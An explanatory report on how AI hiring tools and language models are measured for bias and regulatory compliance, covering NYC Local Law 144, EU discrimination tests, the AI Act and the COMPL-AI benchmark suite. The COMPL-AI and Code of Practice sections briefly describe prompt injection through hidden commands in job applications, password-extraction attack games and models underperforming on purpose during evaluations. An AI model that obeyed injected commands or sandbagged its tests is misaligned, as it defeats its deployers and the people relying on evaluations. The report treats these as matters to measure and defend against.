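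Finally, the result depends on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. A tool that passes 95% of men and 76% of women has a pass-rate ratio of exactly 0.80, yet it rejects women nearly five times as often. In a milder example from the EEOC, a check of arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The pass-rate ratio is 0.94, but the agencies would still find adverse impact because the sample is large and the difference matters in practice. This is a serious weakness of the pass-rate ratio for early screening tools that let most people through.

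### How the city law has worked

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues studied compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer doesn't need an audit if it uses no automated tool or if its tool falls outside the legal definition. The rules cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for instance because its output outweighs every other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

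Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.80, but published ratios are a poor sample of the tools in use and don't show that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair. A company that gets a bad result has good reason to decide that its recruiters, not its software, make the decisions, and to leave the ratio unpublished. Publishing it could help someone sue the company, while the fine for a violation is at most $1,500, although each day of use can count as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues also suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern.

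Checks by the city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may not be actual violations, but a few borderline cases would not explain the gap. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints.

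A complaint-based system was always likely to struggle here, because people rarely complain about something they don't know has happened. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office noted that applicants often don't know a tool has screened them, and that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

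The audits themselves also have problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the law's data requirements and the reliability of the data among its difficulties. They sell software for these audits, so they know the practical obstacles well but also have an interest in better-specified rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence. Two auditors could therefore calculate the ratio correctly and still reach different conclusions about the same tool.

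### Why EU judges have no fixed ratio

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, such as refusing to hire a woman because she is a woman, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the rule serves a legitimate aim by proportionate and necessary means. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that no single metric can represent this test, because judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, how many people it must affect, and what evidence to admit.

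The EU's Court of Justice has described unlawful disparities with phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", and has seldom given percentages. In one case it accepted that there was discrimination where 80% of the people affected were women. In another, an Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60% would probably not be enough. A smaller disparity can be enough if it has persisted for a long time.

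Wachter and colleagues find two comparisons in these judgments. Let D be the protected group's share of the people at a disadvantage, and A its share of the people at an advantage. The first, demographic disparity, is met when D is greater than A. The second, which they call negative dominance, is met when the group makes up more than half of those at a disadvantage and less than half of those at an advantage (D > 50% > A).

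The choice between them can decide a case. In the example with 350 applicants, women are 105 of the 225 people rejected (47%) and 45 of the 125 selected (36%), which counts as demographic disparity but not as negative dominance.

Negative dominance works fairly well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities, who get less protection because they are few. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees that makes a decision harming all 10 Black employees. If the decision also harms 10 white employees, Black employees are no longer a majority of those harmed, so the test detects no discrimination.

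Wachter and colleagues think judges should keep their discretion, because only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to decide what disparity is acceptable. They argue that a developer who builds a threshold into software takes over that decision. But they also warn that if everything is left open, a company could pick whichever metric makes it look best. Courts will need statistics more than they used to, because victims of an algorithm, unlike many victims of human prejudice, usually don't notice anything wrong.

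### Conditional demographic disparity

They propose standardising the evidence and leaving the verdict to the court. Their measure, conditional demographic disparity (CDD), compares D and A among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose the 350 people applied for two jobs, one of which is harder to get.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's share of rejected (D) | Women's share of selected (A) |
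|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 60 of 120 | 15 of 30 | 20% | 20% |
| Office clerk | 20 of 80 | 30 of 120 | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 80 of 200 | 45 of 150 | 47% | 36% |

The overall disparity disappears within each job, because more women applied for the job with fewer openings per applicant. To get one number, a company can average the differences, weighted by the size of each group of applicants:

CDD = Σ nᵢ(Dᵢ − Aᵢ) / n

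where nᵢ is the number of applicants for job i and n is the total. Here CDD is zero, while the plain difference is about 11 percentage points.

The difficulty is choosing what to condition on. The job applied for is usually a fair choice, though less so if the company's own website steers women towards office work. Comparing only people with the same number of years of unbroken employment could hide a real disadvantage to mothers in the statistics. Narrower categories also leave fewer people in each group, which makes chance differences larger. CDD therefore moves the contextual judgement into the choice of categories, where a court can at least see it. Wachter and colleagues concede that the companies running these systems will probably be the only ones with the data to produce the figures.

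Their proposal has been partly tested and also challenged on legal grounds. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) reports on models trained on three well-known data sets about reoffending, income and law students. The researchers used an algorithm that pushes a model towards equal selection rates, then assessed the results with measures including CDD. The algorithm performed differently on each data set, and they concluded that legal fairness depends on the case and its justification. These preliminary results fit the view that a metric can inform a court but shouldn't replace it.

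Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some biased algorithms discriminate directly, for example by relying on a feature that is inseparable from a protected characteristic. Employers can rarely justify direct discrimination. If the three are right, a low conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is no defence in such cases, and an evaluator must also check which features the model uses.

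### What Article 10 requires

The AI Act adds duties that apply to providers before any case reaches court. Under Article 10(2)(f), providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This is especially important where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. For example, if hiring software rejects women and the company retrains it on the people who were hired, the next version will have even fewer examples of successful women in its training data. Article 10(2)(g) requires providers to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they have identified.

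Neither point specifies a metric or an acceptable difference between groups, or requires the provider to publish results. Both concern the data, and software built with balanced data can still treat groups differently. The reference to prohibited discrimination partly addresses this, because the provider has to examine the software's decisions to judge whether the data are likely to lead to such discrimination. Annex IV also requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The provider still chooses the metric, although the draft European standard on managing bias may eventually narrow the choice.

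Under a reasonable reading of the two points, the hiring company would compare the people in the data with the people who apply, check whether recruiters' past judgements differ by group, and measure the software's decisions for each group. It would then record what it changed and test again.

Measuring discrimination requires data on sex and ethnicity. The US Guidelines call for employers to keep such records, but ethnicity is specially protected data under EU law, and many European employers don't collect it. Article 4a of the amended Act allows providers, under strict conditions, to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. But a company that never asked its applicants for this data still has none, and may need to recruit volunteers or create test applications.

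### Equal selection and equal errors

A provider that is free to choose its metric generally can't satisfy all the reasonable ones at once. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable, so the two groups have different base rates. The software selects 80% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable people, whatever their sex. The last column shows what happens if the company selects women at the same rate as men, assuming the best case, in which it selects all the suitable women first.

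| | Men | Women, equal error rates | Women, equal selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people selected | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 | 20 of 70 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Suitable people rejected | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Unsuitable people wrongly selected | 20% | 20% | 29% |

The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If b is a group's base rate, s the share of suitable people selected and f the share of unsuitable people selected, then

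selection rate = b × s + (1 − b) × f.

When s and f are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (b₁ − b₂)(s − f). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if s = f, which would mean the software is as likely to select an unsuitable person as a suitable one.

Other metrics also conflict. In the version with equal error rates, 80% of the selected men are suitable, compared with 63% of the selected women. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan similarly proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that risk scores that mean the same thing for both groups cannot also have balanced errors, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

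The choice of metric depends partly on whether the company trusts its base rates. If recruiters underrated women when they labelled the data, more than 30 of the women were suitable, and equal error rates would reproduce the recruiters' mistake. Selection rates don't rely on those labels, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues prefer such measures. Where suitability is well established, as with a required licence, a difference in selection rates has an obvious explanation, and error rates are more informative.

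The company also cannot equalize selection rates by setting a lower cut-off score for women. Title VII has banned different cut-off scores by race or sex since 1991, and in the EU this would probably be direct discrimination unless it fell within the narrow rules on positive action. The company could lawfully look for a better way to assess everyone, and check whether a requirement that excludes many women is needed for the job.

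### What fixing the metric achieves

The impact ratio has practical advantages over an open-ended duty like the one in Article 10. A small employer can calculate it from four numbers, a journalist can check the arithmetic, and an applicant can compare two employers. Under Article 10, two vendors could both examine their data conscientiously and still report no figures in common.

But a company can meet a fixed metric without reducing discrimination. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the published ratio under New York's measure for scoring tools is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 18 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.11. A vendor that trained its software to equalise scores around the median could produce this result without intending any harm, which is a simple instance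 of Goodhart's law.

Still, New York's poor record is weak evidence against naming a metric. The city sets no pass mark, so the ratio serves as standard evidence, much the role Wachter and colleagues want for CDD. The law failed mainly because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them and the city rarely checked. A better version would define its scope by facts an outsider can verify, such as whether software ranks or filters applications at all. It would also require selection rates at the cut-off actually used, the number of applicants, and a breakdown by job. The hiring company could put those figures in its Article 10 file now, and add error rates for each group wherever it has a reliable judgement of who was suitable.

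## Building a test suite for language models from the AI Act

Suppose the hiring company rebuilds its software on a language model (an AI model that reads and writes text) bought from a large developer. It then has to test a component that it didn't train and that can do far more than sort applications. In October 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI published COMPL-AI, which translates the AI Act into benchmarks for such models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The 12 models they tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. The method is still worth studying because *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) documents nearly every step from legal article to score, and others still build on the work.

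### From six principles to 27 benchmarks

Guldimann and colleagues searched the whole Act for requirements they could restate as properties that researchers study in language models. They grouped these under six ethical principles from Recital 27: human oversight, safety and robustness, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. They left out a seventh, accountability, because the Act names it without defining it. Recitals explain a law but are not legally binding, so the principles can serve only as headings, and the duties have to come from the articles.

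This produced 18 technical requirements, each tagged with the legal categories it applies to: high-risk systems (HR), general-purpose AI models (GP), or only general-purpose models with systemic risk (SR), the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. One language model can fall under several categories. Its developer has duties for the model, while the hiring company has duties for the high-risk system built on it. The tags let each find the requirements that apply to it.

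Guldimann and colleagues found benchmarks for 12 of the 18. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Requirement | Applies to | Main provisions cited | Benchmarks | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and predictability | HR, SR | 15(1), 55(1)(a) | 5 | 0.53–0.90 |
| Resistance to cyberattack | HR, SR | 15(5), 55(1)(d) | 2 | 0.27–0.80 |
| Suitable training data | HR, GP | 10(2)(f), 10(3) | 2 | Not run |
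| No copyright infringement | GP | 53(1)(c) | 1 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Privacy | HR, GP | 2(7) | 1 | 1.00 for all |
| Capabilities and limitations | HR, GP, SR | 13(3)(b), 53(1)(a) | 5 | 0.48–0.91 |
| Interpretability | HR | 13(1), 14(4)(c) | 2 | 0.61–0.98 |
| Disclosure of being an AI | Systems that interact with people | 50(1) | 1 | 0.36–1.00 |
| Traceability of output | Systems that generate content | 50(2) | 1 | 0 for all |
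| Absence of bias | HR, GP | 10, 15(4) | 3 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Absence of discrimination | HR, GP | 10(2)(f), Annex IV | 2 | 0.37–0.63 |
| Harmful content and toxicity | HR, GP | Recitals 75 and 110 | 2 | 0.96–0.99 |

The counts add up to the 27 benchmarks that INSAIT announced at the launch. The team ran at most 23 of them, partly because some tests require training data that developers don't publish.

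The legal basis for these requirements is uneven. The toxicity requirement rests on recitals alone, and the privacy requirement on a statement that other EU data protection law continues to apply. Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results), another requirement without a benchmark, comes from Article 7, which lists what the Commission must consider when it adds uses to the high-risk list. The splitting procedure of Schnitzer and colleagues would have removed this requirement because Article 7 puts no duty on providers.

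### Robustness: changing the question

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The first of the five robustness benchmarks uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The researchers took 500 questions and rewrote them in ten ways that leave the right answer unchanged, for example with typos, synonyms or another dialect. The score is

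min(1, accuracy on rewritten questions / accuracy on original questions).

A model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 76% scores 0.95, the ratio of the two. All 11 models that took this test scored at least 0.94. But the ratio doesn't reflect the model's original accuracy, so a model that guesses at random and is right about a quarter of the time in both versions would score close to 1.

Two other benchmarks change a text slightly so that the right answer flips, then check whether the model's answer changes to match. On film reviews, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.985 and Mistral-7B scored 0.12. Random guessing would score about 0.50, since a review is either positive or negative. Mistral-7B probably gave many of the changed reviews the label that fit the original.

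In the fourth benchmark, the model forecasts a number that cannot fall, such as how many people will have climbed Everest by each of five dates. The score is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the dates and the forecasts. Randomly ordered forecasts score 0.50 on average, so Mistral-7B's 0.58 is barely better than chance. The last benchmark checks how often a model contradicts itself.

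Mistral-7B's robustness score is the plain average:

(0.98 + 0.28 + 0.12 + 0.58 + 0.70) / 5 = 0.53.

The hiring company would learn little from the 0.53 alone. The model handles typos well but misses small changes that reverse a text's meaning, which is a much more serious weakness for reading job applications than trouble with typos would be.

### Resistance to attack

For cybersecurity, the suite tests how models respond to text-based attacks. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that gets a model to ignore its owner's instructions, for example by hiding a command in a job application. The TensorTrust benchmark uses attacks from an online game in which players tried to trick a model guarding a password. An attack succeeds if the model reveals the password or grants access without it. The other benchmark, LLM RuLES, gives the model simple rules, such as keeping a secret, in 14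 scenarios and counts the test cases in which the model breaks none of them.

Claude 3 Opus scored 0.84 on TensorTrust and 0.76 on LLM RuLES, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.66 and 0.88. Their averages are close, at 0.80 and 0.77, but a buyer worried about injected commands had good reason to prefer Claude because of its higher TensorTrust score.

Article 15(5) also covers tampering with the training data or the model itself, and Article 55(1)(d) covers the security of a model's physical infrastructure. Prompts cannot test either of these. A fixed set of attacks is also a poor predictor of the attacks people will invent next, so a low score is stronger evidence of a problem than a high score is of safety.

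### Disclosure of being an AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. Guldimann and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 74 yes/no questions, some of them misleading, about whether the model being tested is human. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Three models scored 1.00. Yi-34B scored 0.36, answering about 47 questions incorrectly.

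This is the most direct of the three translations, but it tests less than the duty requires. A model can get a perfect score without informing people who never ask, and a clear notice above the chat window could inform everyone even if the model scored 0.36. The questions also don't test what the model does when a company instructs it to pose as a human recruiter.

### How the averages work

Guldimann and colleagues average the benchmarks into a score for each requirement, the requirements into a score for each principle, and the principles into an overall score. They use equal weights at each level because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But some principles have more benchmarked requirements than others, so the requirements don't count equally in the overall score. Toxicity, the requirement that rests only on recitals, counts the most. It makes up a fifth of the overall score because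 it is the only benchmarked requirement under its principle. Disclosure shares its principle with three others, so it makes up a twentieth.

Missing results matter too. GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score combines capabilities, interpretability, disclosure and traceability:

(0.89 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0) / 4 = 0.71.

The zero is for traceability, because no model came with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise machine-written text. The team could not run the interpretability tests on Claude 3 Opus, so its transparency score of 0.64 is the average of its other three results. Claude came second overall with 0.82, possibly only because of the missing tests. If it had matched GPT-4 Turbo's 0.98 on interpretability, its transparency score would have been 0.72, and the two models would have tied for first place overall at 0.84.

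The paper also reports an overall score that averages the requirements directly. Averaging by principle puts Yi-34B ahead of Mixtral-8x7B by 0.75 to 0.74, while averaging by requirement puts Mixtral ahead by 0.69 to 0.68. Differences this small shouldn't influence the choice of model.

The researchers set no pass mark, explaining that they cannot convert a score into a statement about compliance without official standards. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, an outside summary, likewise treats the scores as relative. The researchers are right not to set a pass mark, but people who approve AI systems need a cut-off and will add their own if the suite doesn't provide one.

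*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for staff at BNP Paribas that builds on COMPL-AI's requirements and sorts scores into bands with cut-offs at 0.40 and 0.70. It describes these cut-offs as policy choices rather than properties of the Act. The dashboard's overall score weights resistance to attack at 35%, toxicity at 25%, and privacy and robustness at 20% each. Four small models scored between 58.9 and 67.0 out of 100, all in the middle band. All four got 1.000 for robustness, because a simpler check had replaced the real test, and 0.728 for privacy, because that test scans a set of artificial documents and does not involve the model. These two constants add about 35 points to every total, so more than half of each model's overall score does not depend on the model.

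Quériaux and colleagues disclose both problems, and the dashboard marks the substitute check, but readers can still miss such details. In a study with ten of the bank's staff, nearly all AI researchers, participants answered 70% of factual questions about a set of results correctly with the dashboard, compared with 45% from the raw files. However, the dashboard made it harder to count how many benchmarks had run, because it groups them by requirement. Three participants counted correctly with the dashboard, compared with seven from the raw files.

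### What the 2024 results showed

Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. Models with strong capabilities did not always score well in other areas. Qwen1.5-72B, for example, scored 0.71 on capabilities but had the lowest scores on interpretability and discrimination.

Of the tests that could distinguish between models, models did worst on those for discrimination. In one test, the model recommends 20 films by a given director, then does so again when given the user's religion, gender or another characteristic. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number on either. If half the recommendations change, the lists share 10 of 30 films, which gives 0.33. For each characteristic, the researchers kept the score of the group with the least overlap. The 12 models scored between 0.02 and 0.41. Discrimination may explain some of the low scores, but a model whose recommendations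 vary from run to run would also score low, even if the user's religion had no effect on them.

In the other test, the model guesses from personal details whether someone earns more than a certain amount. The score falls as the gaps between men and women widen, both in the rate of positive answers and in error rates. Mistral-7B and Yi-34B scored a perfect 1.00. If more men than women in the data are high earners, as is usual, the conflict between equal selection and equal errors applies here too, and these scores suggest that the models gave nearly everyone the same answer. The suite doesn't report accuracy on this task, so readers can't check this.

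The privacy test was inconclusive. Guldimann and colleagues asked 12 models for the email addresses of people named in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and all 12 scored a perfect 1.00. They don't take this as evidence that the models protect privacy. Without a model's training data, they cannot know whose details it might have memorised, so they may have asked about the wrong people. The copyright test, which uses passages from books, has the same weakness. They describe both tests as largely ineffective but still include them in the overall score. Without the principle that covers these two tests, GPT-4 Turbo's overall score would drop from 0.84 to 0.80 and Mistral-7B's from 0.72 to 0.66.

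They are less cautious about toxicity, where they take scores of 0.96 and above as a sign of strong safety training. One of the two tests gives the model harmful instructions, such as explaining how to steal someone's identity, and checks the reply with a toxic-language detector. A polite, complete guide to identity theft could pass, so the scores show only that the models avoided abusive wording.

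### What the suite could not measure

COMPL-AI sets no technical requirement for the model under the principle of human agency and oversight, because Guldimann and colleagues reason that oversight depends on the system and the people around it. That is a fair reading, but it leaves nearly all of Article 14 untested, including automation bias and the stop button.

The list includes corrigibility and explainability, but the suite has no test for either. The researchers found no clear technical definition of corrigibility, and no tool that rigorously explains why a language model produced a given answer. A model can explain itself when asked, but its explanation may not match what it did. The other four requirements without benchmarks are a general description, environmental impact, a summary of risks, and a summary of evaluations. The suite uses forms for the first two and compiles the summaries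 from its other results.

For interpretability, the suite substitutes a measure of calibration. The researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of answers in band i, n the total, aᵢ the share that are correct and cᵢ the average confidence. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right, the error for that band is 0.20. One test has the model assess its own answers to trivia questions. The other uses the probabilities it assigns to film titles described in emojis.

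Article 14(4)(c) requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly. Reliable confidence scores help a recruiter decide when to look more closely, but they don't explain why the software rejected someone. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration covers only part of interpretability, so the label "calibration" would have been clearer than one that sounds like the legal duty. The problem extends beyond this suite. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects objections that compliance with the Act may be difficult or impossible to measure, partly because there are no agreed benchmarks for bias and interpretability.

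### Testing a model and testing a system

The researchers tested models on their own because they had no access to the systems built on them. This is appropriate for duties that concern a general-purpose model, such as documenting its evaluation results. However, Articles 9 to 15 apply to high-risk systems, and the model is only one part of such a system.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C). Behaviour B depends on the model M, the scaffolding S (instructions, memory, tools and user interface) and the context C (users, task and oversight). A test of the model alone holds S and C fixed or leaves them out. The paper examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that current evidence comes mostly from single responses, which cannot support claims about a system in use.

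In the hiring software, S includes the program that extracts text from applications. If it drops the second page of long CVs, suitable applicants can be overlooked however robust the model is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the more general point that systems often combine several models with outside data sources, and failures can begin in data collection or in how the parts fit together. The rest of the system can also compensate for a model's weaknesses. A model that often follows injected commands does less damage if the software removes hidden text from applications and the model can only suggest a score. The same model is more dangerous if it can also email applicants.

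The company can therefore use model scores to choose between models and see where its system needs extra safeguards, but it needs separate tests for Article 15. For robustness, it could reword 200 applications without changing anyone's qualifications, run both versions through the complete software, and count how many recommendations change.

Researchers have begun building legal benchmarks that are closer to real use. *EU-Agent-Bench* gives AI agents ordinary requests that they can carry out lawfully or unlawfully, and checks their actions against a rubric based on the relevant legislation. It tests what an agent does as well as what it writes, though only in prepared scenarios.

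### Reception and later versions

A European Commission spokesperson welcomed COMPL-AI as a "first step", according to The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations*. Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?* reports that the researchers gave their results to the EU AI Office, the Commission department responsible for general-purpose models. The researchers state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results should not be read as legally binding.

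Other parts of the project are hard to reconcile with that disclaimer. The paper concludes that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, mainly because their developers disclosed too little about training, although the duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. It also says that the aim was not to present a public leaderboard. But LatticeFlow AI, which also sells evaluation services, hosts an "EU AI Act Compliance Leaderboard" that went up the same month as the paper, according to the change history of the company's *compl-ai-board*. A buyer who sees a model at the top of a list with that name will probably assume it complies.

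A more basic objection is that someone else could have chosen different tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which describes a similar project, concedes that turning legal categories into measurements "necessarily involves judgment" and that experts may disagree about the best evidence. Guldimann and colleagues answer that they chose breadth over depth, inherited the limits of existing benchmarks, and published their code so that others could improve the mapping. Their choices are easier to dispute because the code is public, but they could still be wrong.

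The two suites show how much those choices can matter. Llama 3-8B scored 0.54 and Mistral-7B scored 0.27 on COMPL-AI's tests of resistance to attack. Quériaux and colleagues used other tests for the same requirement and gave Llama 3.1 8B 0.375 and Mistral 7B 0.500. The Llama versions differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the two reports would lead a buyer to opposite conclusions about which model resists attack better.

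COMPL-AI has changed considerably since its launch. The team added results for Google's Gemini, and INSAIT reported that smaller models derived from DeepSeek did well at limiting toxic content but poorly on cybersecurity and bias. The project page, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), describes a second version, still in progress, built on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. It lists 27 tests under nine requirements, including a new group on truthfulness. The privacy, copyright, watermark and training-data tests are missing from the list. Nine tests now measure capabilities, up from five, even though the 2024 paper warned developers against focusing too much on capabilities.

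The team also plans to replace benchmarks that are no longer useful and to cover the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The page gives no scores for the new version, and the team warns there against comparing its results with the old ones, even on the same benchmark, because the method has changed. For example, some multiple-choice tests are now scored on the model's written answer rather than on the probabilities it assigned to each option. A company that puts a COMPL-AI score in its technical documentation should therefore also record the version, the settings and the result of each benchmark.

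## Evaluating general-purpose models for systemic risk

The developer of the language model inside the hiring software has legal duties of its own. If the model is among the most capable on the market, Article 55(1)(a) requires the developer to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point to this as one of the Act's undefined evaluation duties. To find and reduce systemic risk, the developer must also run adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(a) already applies, unlike Articles 9 to 15.

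"Standardised" and "state of the art" can conflict, because a protocol becomes standard only after many people have used it and agreed on it, and by then researchers have often moved on to something better. The standards that JTC 21 is writing don't resolve this conflict, because they are for high-risk systems. Most large developers rely instead on the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), which favours the newest methods over the most settled ones. Signatories commit to evaluations that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The chapter gives benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a task only as examples.

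### From Article 55 to a release decision

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will judge risk. The signatory then takes each model through a series of steps before release.

| Step | What the Code requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | Acceptance criteria with reasons, in a framework confirmed at least two weeks before release | The criteria |
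| Identify risks | Four specified risks, plus any others the company finds in a structured search | Which other risks count as systemic, and how detailed the scenarios are |
| Evaluate | Valid, reproducible tests, including open-ended ones | The tests, tasks and scoring |
| Estimate | Probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers or words such as "moderate" |
| Involve outsiders | Tests by qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Which evaluators |
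| Accept or reject | A comparison with the criteria, including a safety margin | The size of the margin, and the verdict |
| Report | A Model Report to the AI Office by the time of release | How to justify the decision |

The four specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

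Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a cyber risk tier at 50 successes in 100 simulated break-ins. Its model succeeds at 20 with a basic set-up and at 45 with better tools, more computing time and several attempts at each task. The second figure is the relevant one, because the Code requires testers to elicit at least as much capability from a model as the attackers in their scenario could. Testers must also guard against a model that underperforms on purpose.

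A result of 45 is below the tier, but the safety margin has to allow for later improvements and for weaknesses in the tests. With a margin of 10 tasks, the developer has to treat the tier as reached at 40, so this model counts as reaching it, but with a margin of 3 it doesn't. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, which doesn't help anyone choose between 3 and 10.

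Reaching a tier doesn't rule out release. The framework has to describe the safeguards needed at each tier, and the company may go ahead if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and it must also add safeguards and reassess the risk.

The two-week deadline stops a company from inventing its criteria after launch, but the company may still update its framework at any time. It could, for example, move the cyber tier from 50 to 60 after a first round of tests, as long as the new version is ready two weeks before release. It must record the change and the reason in a changelog and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office could therefore see the change, though the public might not.

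The requirement for outside evaluation also has exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its new model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it has to count the missing tests as extra uncertainty.

The Model Report is the most useful part for anyone checking the work. It must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The company generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework based mainly on the Code. It consists of example wording and placeholder sections, which shows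 roughly how much the Code leaves each company to write.

### What public benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) examined how far a developer could rely on existing benchmarks for the evaluation step. The study used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities from the Code that each question tests. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding security flaws, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as making up facts.

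To check the model's labels, experts annotated 597 of the questions. Agreement between the model and the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which is high for this kind of work.

| Subject | Questions | Average share of each benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
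| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. They are averages across benchmarks, so that MMLU, which supplies 59% of the questions, doesn't dominate the results.

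The large numbers are somewhat suspect. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU exam questions, counted because a wrong answer is a false statement. By that standard, almost any quiz tests for hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making it up. They also report 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, but this counts questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, are about manipulating, persuading or deceiving people.

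The small counts are hard to validate. With 17 relevant questions among nearly 195,000, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the agreement scores reveal little about how well Gemini recognises them. The zero counts are still believable, because nobody would expect a school exam or a common-sense quiz to test whether a model can evade oversight.

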